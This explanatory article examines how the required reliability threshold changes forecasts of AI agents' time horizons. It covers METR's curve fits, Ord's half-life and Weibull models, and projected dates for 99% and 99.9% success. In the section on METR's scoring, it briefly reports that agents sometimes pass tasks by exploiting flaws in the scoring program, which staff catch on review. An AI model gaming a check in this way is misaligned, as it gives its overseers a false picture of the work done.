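# How the choice of reliability threshold changes forecasts of when agentic AI arrives

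## Why does a forecast depend on the success rate required?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files or running code, and using the results to choose the next action. A coding agent, for example, might receive a bug report, find and change the faulty line, and rerun the tests. Since 2025, researchers have measured the length of tasks that agents can finish and extended the trend to forecast when agents will take over work that now occupies people for days or months. Each forecast depends on how often the agent is required to succeed, and changing that requirement can move the date by years.

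Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, extended the trend in agents' performance since 2019 and estimated that by around mid-2029 agents would succeed half the time at software projects that take a skilled programmer a month, or about 167 working hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same data and made the simplest assumption about failure, that an agent runs the same risk of going wrong in every minute's worth of human work. On this half-life model, the same trend would bring agents to a 99% success rate on the same projects about four years later, in 2033.

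Newer measurements have brought both the 50% date and the 99% date forward. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven. At that pace, the wait between the two dates shrinks to a little under two years, if the half-life model still holds.

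### Measuring success and measuring length

An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that end in a correct result, and its failure rate is the rest. An agent that fixes 80 bugs out of 100 has a success rate of 80% and a failure rate of 20%. Percentages are a poor measure near 100%, because the step from 98% to 99% looks tiny but halves the failure rate. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, show the difference better. A success rate of 80% is odds of four to one, 98% is 49 to one and 99% is 99 to one. Engineers also count in nines, where each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold.

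| Success rate | Failure rate | Odds of success | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | none |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | 4 to 1 | less than one |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 | one |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | two |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | three |

A reliability threshold is the success rate an AI system must reach before a forecaster counts a capability as having arrived. If agents handle four in five refund requests correctly, a forecaster with an 80% threshold will say that capability has arrived, while one with a 99% threshold will not.

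METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. Kwa and colleagues' examples range from picking out the shell script in a list of four files (three seconds), to fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (nine minutes), to speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies (eight hours). An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert that long.

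A time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Agents usually finish much faster, so the figure is not the time an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. In a long task, the parts depend on one another, as when debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

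An agent has a different time horizon for each success rate. Its 80% horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2025 that a one-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to less than a minute at 99%. On the curve METR fits, moving from 50% to 80% multiplied the odds of success by four and divided the task length by about four. Moving from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by about a hundred, so it should divide the length by about a hundred. Epoch AI called this a naive extrapolation because METR had too little data to check it.

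The doubling time is how many months the best available horizon takes to double. The crossing date is when the trend line reaches a chosen task length at a chosen success rate. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher put the best agents' horizon at about two hours, at 50% success, in September 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, the crossing date for four hours was April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached four hours early, according to the estimate METR published in December 2025, though the error range ran from under two hours to over twenty.

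Some doublings of task length may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Any argument that converts extra reliability into extra task length, and extra length into months, depends on doublings being equally hard.

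### What "arrival" leaves open

Whether agents will "do the work" by a certain year depends on the kind of task, its length and the success rate required.

Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision than for software work, and put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Performance also varies widely within AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added tasks that call for judgment. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

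Task length gets more attention than the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because a new employee starts to be worth the salary after about that long. Under a steady trend, requiring a task twice as long delays the forecast by one doubling time. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% delays it far more. On the half-life model, an agent that finishes 99% of month-long projects would also finish half of all projects that take a person nearly six years. Readers who would doubt a forecast of six-year projects may accept "reliably does a month's work" without noticing that the two claims are equivalent on this model.

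Headlines mostly give the kind of task and its length, but not the success rate. Faisal's headline says that AI can finish a week's worth of human work, but not how often. The abstract of Kwa and colleagues' paper specifies a 50% success rate for its earlier claims, but gives no rate for its final prediction that within five years AI will automate many software tasks that take humans a month. Readers are left to assume a rate, and most people would expect a colleague who "can finish" a job to succeed well over half the time.

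A forecast is easier to check when it specifies the type of task, its length and the success rate, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks of about 24 hours, with a low guess of 15 hours and a high guess of 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

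### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

Even when a forecast gives a success rate, it can be unclear what that rate measures. For example, "This agent is 99% reliable" can be read in at least three ways.

A 99% success rate may describe how many tasks an agent can do. Given a hundred different bugs, it would fix the same ninety-nine on every attempt and fail at the other one every time. Retrying wouldn't help, but knowing in advance which bug the agent can't fix would let a person take it.

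A 99% success rate may describe repeated attempts at a single task. Given the same bug a hundred times, the agent fixes it ninety-nine times and fails once. A second try helps a great deal if somebody notices the failure, because two independent attempts both fail only once in ten thousand times. Researchers use the word "consistency" for whether an agent that succeeds once at a task succeeds every time it repeats it.

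Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and unpredictably on others. METR examined a GPT-5 agent with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks near that length, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would complete about half of such tasks, but retrying would not raise that share much. Published time horizons pool tasks and attempts, so a 99% horizon would mean 99 successes in 100 attempts spread over many tasks of that length.

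The last reading, in which the success rate applies to each step of a task, is the most likely to mislead. If each step has a 99% chance of success and any error makes the whole task fail, an agent completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote 99% per step while most of a customer's 100-step tasks fail.

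That multiplication assumes that an error at any step can make the task fail and that no later step repairs an earlier one, and neither is generally true. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Errors in most of the other 96 would have done little harm by themselves, though a mistaken lookup early on can lead the agent to message the wrong person. The number of steps can also be partly a result of errors, since an agent that keeps failing and retrying can take eighty operations to do a job that needs twenty. A success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to the success rate per task unless one knows which steps matter and how well the agent recovers.

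### Two expectations about the last errors

One view is that raising the required success rate to 99% or beyond barely changes the trend, so high reliability follows the headline trend after a fixed delay. METR takes roughly this position. It has too few suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon, but it expects higher success rates to show a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar speeds, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the original data. Ord's half-life model gives a reason to expect this. If the risk of failure per minute of work halves every seven months, then every horizon doubles every seven months, whatever the success rate. A forecaster could then work out the delay once and add it to any headline date. However, the evidence covers only the range from 50% to 80%, a fourfold rise in the odds of success, and getting from 80% to 99% takes a further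 rise of about twenty-five times.

The rival expectation is that agents stop making crude mistakes early, and that the remaining errors decline more slowly because they are rarer, odder and harder to train away. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by type of error. A 2023 version of GPT-4 failed by repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 cases, while o1, a later model, did so in only 2 of 32. Giving up too early rose from 8 cases to 16. Some of this shift may be because o1's failures came from harder tasks. METR also writes, in a note on its method, that an agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

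Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the slowdown is already visible. At 80% success, extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. These results are a serious problem for the forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of reliability, because Naam compares tidy benchmarks with messy office work at the same 80% success rate. Isolating the effect of the rate would require comparing the growth of the 50% and 80% horizons within the same work.

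The strongest version of the slow-errors view includes an error floor, a share of failures that does not shrink when tasks get shorter or the system grows. If one request in fifty is so garbled that no agent could guess what the customer wanted, success cannot exceed 98%, and agents never reach a 99% threshold, however steep the headline trend.

Short tasks can help distinguish the two expectations. On the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of one working week should fail at about one in 58 tasks that take a person an hour, and a successor with a horizon of one working month should fail at about one in 240. If the last errors are hard to eliminate, the failure rate on these tasks will fall by much less than a factor of four, even if the 50% horizon grows as forecast.

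## What do 50% and 80% time horizons show?

The view that high reliability follows the headline trend after a fixed delay is based on METR's 50% and 80% time horizons, which doubled at the same pace from 2019 to early 2025. In early 2026 the 50% horizon seemed to grow much faster, and observers disagreed about whether the agents had changed or the measurement was misleading. Settling this requires understanding how METR estimates the two horizons from a few hundred tasks.

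### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues gathered 170: 66 single actions that take a programmer between one and thirty seconds, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and thirty hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human times.

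A task's measured length depends a good deal on who is timed. In a side experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained that code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour METR task therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but might take someone who already knows the project less than half an hour.

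Next, METR gives each agent the same instructions and has it attempt every task about six times (eight in the original study). A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Six attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all fails if attempts were independent, but the actual share was 83%.

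Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length, so that going from ten minutes to twenty counts as much as going from one hour to two. The curve is simplest in odds:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are one to one. With a slope of 1, doubling the task length halves the odds, and with a smaller slope they fall more slowly. METR's software searches for the values of h and β that make the agent's passes and fails most probable.

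*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. On a logistic curve, these figures imply a slope of about 0.8, so each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. The curve gives a success rate of about 66% on a one-hour task and about 26% on an eight-hour task.

The same equation, turned round, gives the horizon at any success rate p. METR set it out in a technical note of March 2026:

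horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

At 80%, the fraction in the inner brackets is one quarter. The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on the slope, and a flatter curve means a wider gap. Much of the later argument about the two horizons depends on whether METR estimated the slope correctly.

METR made 50% the headline rate partly by convention. Its method comes from psychological testing, which places a person's ability at the difficulty where they have an even chance of success. The 50% horizon is also the easiest to estimate, since it is h itself. An 80% horizon requires both h and the slope, and the slope depends on how the agent does on the easiest and the hardest tasks. In METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". Because the curve has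 only two adjustable numbers, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easy ones.

### The same pace until 2025

The original estimates of the doubling time were 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. These are indistinguishable, since the 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure ran from 166 to 240 days. Across models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes, so that ratio would put its 80% horizon at roughly 9 to 14 minutes.

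A fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons equals two doublings, and a sixfold gap equals about 2.6. At 207 days per doubling, a forecaster who required 80% reliability had to add 14 to 18 months to a date based on 50% reliability.

The matching doubling times are weaker evidence than they look on a chart, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve. If the curve's slope stays the same from model to model, the two horizons must grow together. In effect, Kwa and colleagues found that the slope did not drift much between 2019 and early 2025. This supports a fixed delay between 50% and 80%, although the curve fit the data imperfectly. The original charts showed a jump in success between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, which a single smooth curve cannot reproduce.

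Even with a steady gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, the choice between them affected how people judged other forecasts. When METR released GPT-5's results in August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo called its 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, because one of the scenario's curves was at about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 50% horizon of more than two hours would have seemed much weaker evidence against the same curve.

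### More tasks, then a correction

By the end of 2025 the best agents were succeeding at most of METR's tasks, and the suite had few long tasks left to test them on. In January 2026 METR (2026) released an enlarged version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were faulty or easy to cheat, and revised 53 more, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

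The new suite narrowed the error ranges. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new suite also made progress look faster. The 50% horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, compared with 165 days on the old suite, and every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with 109. This happened because estimates for older models fell (one version of GPT-4 lost 57%) while estimates for newer ones rose (GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214). The agents' abilities had not changed. METR concluded that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so gave a slightly different trend.

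In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. Two weeks later it found a mistake in its curve-fitting. The software penalized steep slopes, a common statistical precaution, strongly enough to flatten every curve. For the strongest models, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose slightly, to about 1 hour 10 minutes.

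Cotra, who had joined METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected 50% time horizon and advised against taking the estimate literally. The longest tasks in the suite took a person about 30 hours, so the top of that interval was longer than any task METR had tested. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's page included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

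### Had the 50% horizon pulled away?

The enlarged suite and Opus 4.6 set off an argument that ran through February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January release, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning became expensive to scale.

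Some readers saw a different pattern in the 80% chart. One commenter described little movement after GPT-4, then fast growth as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier pace after o3. Another pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay roughly on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its 50% horizon was attracting so much attention. On this reading, the newest agents could sometimes finish much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on medium ones. If so, the delay between a 50% date and an 80% date was growing, and forecasters could no longer treat it as constant.

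One person replied that such a split was "pretty weird", because the two horizons had always moved together and tasks that models complete half the time usually become tasks that later models complete fairly reliably. The rival explanation was that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. One commenter relayed this argument from a friend, who had noticed that the 50% figures were also growing much faster than ever before. Another answered that people at METR agreed, and linked to a post by Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, as saying that the problem also affected recent models other than Opus 4.6. At least one participant wanted to see a few more models before deciding.

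METR's March note gave a mechanism for the noise explanation. Its curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance on a group of tasks and the agent completes only 90%, that result is so improbable under the curve that the fitted slope becomes flatter. The flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one. There are no tasks longer than 30 hours to lower the curve at the long end.

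In one test, METR changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Although this hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one, its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried other ways of drawing the curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR tested each kind of curve by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the remaining results and checking how well it predicted the hidden ones. Curves with the same slope for every model predicted best. Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

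The task lengths also contain errors. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that appear longest probably have lengths that are too high by chance, which raises the 50% horizon of the best agents. To correct for this, METR added artificial noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed Opus 4.6's horizon very little and sometimes more than doubled it.

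| Agent and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, original suite | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, original suite | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 estimate | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 5 |
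| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |

With either of the last two methods, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 returns to the four-to-sixfold range of the original study. The shared-slope result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single slope forces the same ratio on every model and would hide a real divergence. Its better predictions do show that giving each model its own slope added more noise than information. The correction for noisy task lengths is more persuasive, because it kept a separate slope for Opus 4.6 and still brought the ratio down to six. On balance, the 50% horizon was too high and the 80% horizon somewhat too low, and there is little evidence that the two have truly diverged.

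The choice of tasks can shift a single model's time horizon just as much. When the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, were removed, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the model was simply good at optimisation problems.

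The occasional failures on trivial tasks are still real, regardless of their effect on the curve. One of METR's alternative curves allows for them by capping the success rate at 99.5%, so that even the easiest task carries a one-in-200 chance of failure. METR took the figure from research on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks, and did not examine the choice closely. A cap like this hardly changes a 50% horizon, but it would make a 99.9% horizon impossible to reach, however much models improved.

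### Stable doubling times, movable horizons

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reworks the step in which METR estimates task lengths from human attempts. METR treats each length as exact. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the lengths through to the horizons and the trend, and tried several approaches. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

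The horizons moved much more. If the people METR timed were, as a group, unrepresentatively fast or slow by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish the task. METR had left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

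A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. An error of that size shifts every crossing date by a little over four months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November 2026, and by more than eight months at the old doubling time of seven months. An error in the doubling time itself matters less over fewer doublings. Going from a working week to a working month takes about two doublings, so a 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time shifts the date by less than a month, compared with more than three months over ten doublings.

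ErnestScribbler's result covers errors in timing a fixed set of tasks, but changing the tasks has moved the doubling time considerably more. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened it by about 20% for models since 2023. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspected that the difference came from SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, which describe how long a project's maintainers would need and may understate how long a contractor would spend on the easier bugs.

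An untested bias could change the estimated doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth in horizons would be understated. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this. Few of the longest tasks have human times, so most of their lengths are estimates. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that a consistent error in these estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

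In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that, according to Newsroom America, would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. These tasks ease the shortage of long tasks that made Opus 4.6's time horizon so uncertain, but they make the results depend more on estimated task lengths. Models did worse than people at one of the new judgment tasks, rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said that much more work was needed.

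The delay between reaching 50% and 80% reliability is less sensitive to these errors than either date. A mistake that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves both horizons together and does not change the ratio between them. The delay depends on the slope, and the dispute over Opus 4.6 gives a fair idea of how far off the slope might be. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, as the better-behaved estimates suggest, a forecaster who requires 80% must add a little over eight months at the November 2026 pace. If it is one-tenth as long, as in METR's corrected figures, the delay is about a year.

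## How much later do 99% and 99.9% reliability come?

METR has published time horizons only for 50% and 80% success, so any date for 99% is an extrapolation. Two simple ways to extrapolate are to extend METR's fitted curve and to use Ord's half-life model, which is based on how errors accumulate over the steps of a task. They give similar results. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% delays a forecast by six to eight doublings of task length, or roughly two years at the November 2026 doubling rate.

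### Extending METR's curve

Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides of METR's formula, odds = (h ÷ t)^β, gives

log₂(odds) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

The last term counts how many times one must halve the 50% horizon to get down to a task of length t. Those halvings are the doublings that a forecaster loses by asking for a higher success rate:

doublings lost = log₂(odds) ÷ β

Statisticians often write the same curve as logit(p) = −b × log₂(t ÷ h), where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds and b is 0.69 times β.

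The odds of success at 80% are 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2. The logarithm of the odds is 6.6 at 99% and 10.0 at 99.9%. The slope, β, is 2 divided by the number of doublings between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. In the figures that Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, just under two doublings apart. Its β is therefore 1.01, and its 99% horizon is 6.5 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes are about 2.5 doublings apart, which lowers β to 0.81 and puts its 99% horizon 8.1 doublings below its 50% horizon.

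Small differences in slope have a large effect at 99% reliability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon is 38 seconds and GPT-5's is 29 seconds, although GPT-5's 50% horizon is more than twice as long. Noise in the slopes is a likelier explanation than a real decline. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumed a slope of roughly 0.6 in natural logarithms, the average on its original tasks, which lies between the two models' slopes. In the notation above that is a β of 0.87, and reaching 99% takes 7.7 more doublings than reaching 50%.

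None of this tests the curve, since solving for β from a pair merely recovers the slope that METR's software had already chosen.

### From step errors to a half-life

If each step is 99% reliable, a hundred-step task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). The same calculation gives 90% for ten steps, 80% for 22, 50% for 69 and 25% for 138. The success rate halves every 69 steps.

Ord extended this from steps to minutes of human work by assuming that an agent has a constant hazard rate, the term in survival analysis for the chance of failing in the next moment. Under this assumption, an agent is equally likely to finish an hour-long task whether it consists of six ten-minute steps or of one twenty-minute step and forty one-minute steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing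 two days' work.

In symbols:

success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

horizon at p = h × log₂(1 ÷ p)

At 80% reliability, log₂(1 ÷ p) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of it. The model has one adjustable parameter, the half-life h, while METR's curve has two.

Ord tested the half-life model by drawing exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. The curves fit some agents better than METR's did and others worse, and Ord judged the overall fit about as good. Ord did not run a formal comparison and called the result suggestive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, against METR's 15, a gap that Ord attributed to noise. The gaps for other AI models are harder to attribute to noise, because the half-life model always places the 80% horizon 3.1 times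 below the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times. The half-life model therefore probably understates the wait for high reliability.

People's success rates did not follow a half-life either. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate per hour were constant, they would succeed less than 0.5% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their own mistakes, or that the chart mixes stronger and weaker people, which makes the average success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

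*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found direct evidence of step-by-step decay in 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length. Success fell geometrically as the number of steps grew, as the half-life model requires, but the rate of decay depended almost as much on the task as on the AI model. It was steepest where one misapplied edit early on spoiled every later step. A forecaster therefore cannot apply an agent's half-life on one kind of work to another.

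### Doublings, months and dates

The table gives the number of doublings by which each horizon trails the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope | METR's curve, GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 12.2 |

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the delay in months. Using the half-life model and a doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated that 80%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% reliability come about one, two, four and six years after 50% reliability. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delays are about half as long.

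The dates start from Faisal's figures, in which agents reached tasks about a working week long in November 2026. If that is a 50% horizon and it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027. In the next table, the half-life model gives the shorter delays and earlier dates, and GPT-5's slope gives the longer delays and later dates.

| Success rate | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Date for 200-hour tasks at 3.6 months |
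|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none | July 2027 |
| 80% | 6 to 9 months | 11 to 17 months | January to April 2028 |
| 90% | 10 to 14 months | 19 to 27 months | May to September 2028 |
| 99% | 22 to 29 months | 43 to 57 months | May to December 2029 |
| 99.9% | 34 to 44 months | 66 to 86 months | May 2030 to March 2031 |

Someone who takes "AI will do five-week projects by July 2027" to mean that AI will do them dependably is therefore expecting this about two years too early on the most favorable assumptions, and at least three years too early if "dependably" means one failure in a thousand. The choice of curve matters less, shifting the 99% date by about seven months.

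After 90%, each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same number of horizon doublings. In the half-life model, the failure rate on a short task is nearly proportional to the task's length divided by the horizon, so cutting failures tenfold takes a horizon ten times as long. That is 3.3 doublings, or one year at 3.6 months per doubling and almost two years at seven. With GPT-5's slope, it is 4.1 doublings, or 15 months at the faster rate. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla, has said that every nine takes the same amount of work in self-driving cars. In these models, the pattern follows from the math, because both curves turn a tenfold cut in failures into a fixed multiple of task length.

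On the half-life model, an agent that completes 99.9% of one-hour tasks would complete half of the tasks that take a person 690 hours, or about four working months. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope the figure is about 920 hours, and with GPT-5's it is 4,800 hours, or more than two working years. If the length of task that agents complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach 99.9% on one-hour tasks between February and December 2028, depending on which figure is used.

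### When the curve changes shape

The delay between lower and higher reliability thresholds stays fixed only if the curve of success rate against task length shifts towards longer tasks without changing shape. If the curve also flattens, the task lengths that AI can complete with 99% and 99.9% reliability fall further behind those it can complete at lower thresholds.

Suppose the 50% horizon grows tenfold in a year, as it does at 3.6 months per doubling, while the slope β falls from GPT-5's 0.81 to 0.60, the value implied by METR's corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between the 50% and 99% horizons widens from 8.1 doublings to 11.1, which offsets nearly all of the year's progress, so the 99% horizon grows by only about a quarter. The 99.9% horizon shrinks to less than half its former length, so work that requires the highest reliability becomes harder to hand over. Better estimates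 for Opus 4.6 put its slope back near the older models', so this has probably not happened, but a chart of 50% horizons would not show it if it had.

Ord has since given up the constant hazard rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credited an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The Weibull adds a number k to the half-life model:

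success = 2^(−(t ÷ h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every agent, and Ord put the typical value at about 0.6. The number of doublings lost is the half-life model's number divided by k, so when k is 0.6, it is 10.2 for a 99% success rate and 15.7 for 99.9%. That would move the dates for 200-hour tasks to August 2030 at 99% and April 2032 at 99.9%.

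METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and the two nearly coincide in the middle but diverge at high reliability. Ord reported that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, a difference of more than four doublings. Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Some of the gap comes from how each curve fits the whole range of tasks. If both pass through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, they differ by only one doubling at 99% and two at 99.9%. The table's dates for 99% are therefore less certain than its ranges suggest, and they are more likely to be too early than too late.

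A k below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work. If every task has a constant risk of failure per minute, but some tasks are much riskier than others, average success drops quickly with length at first, as the risky tasks start to fail, and then slowly, because most of the remaining successes are on safe tasks. The average curve then has a declining hazard (failure risk per minute) although no individual task does. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a METR-style curve fits such a mixture whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and that it fits a risk that rises during a task just as well.

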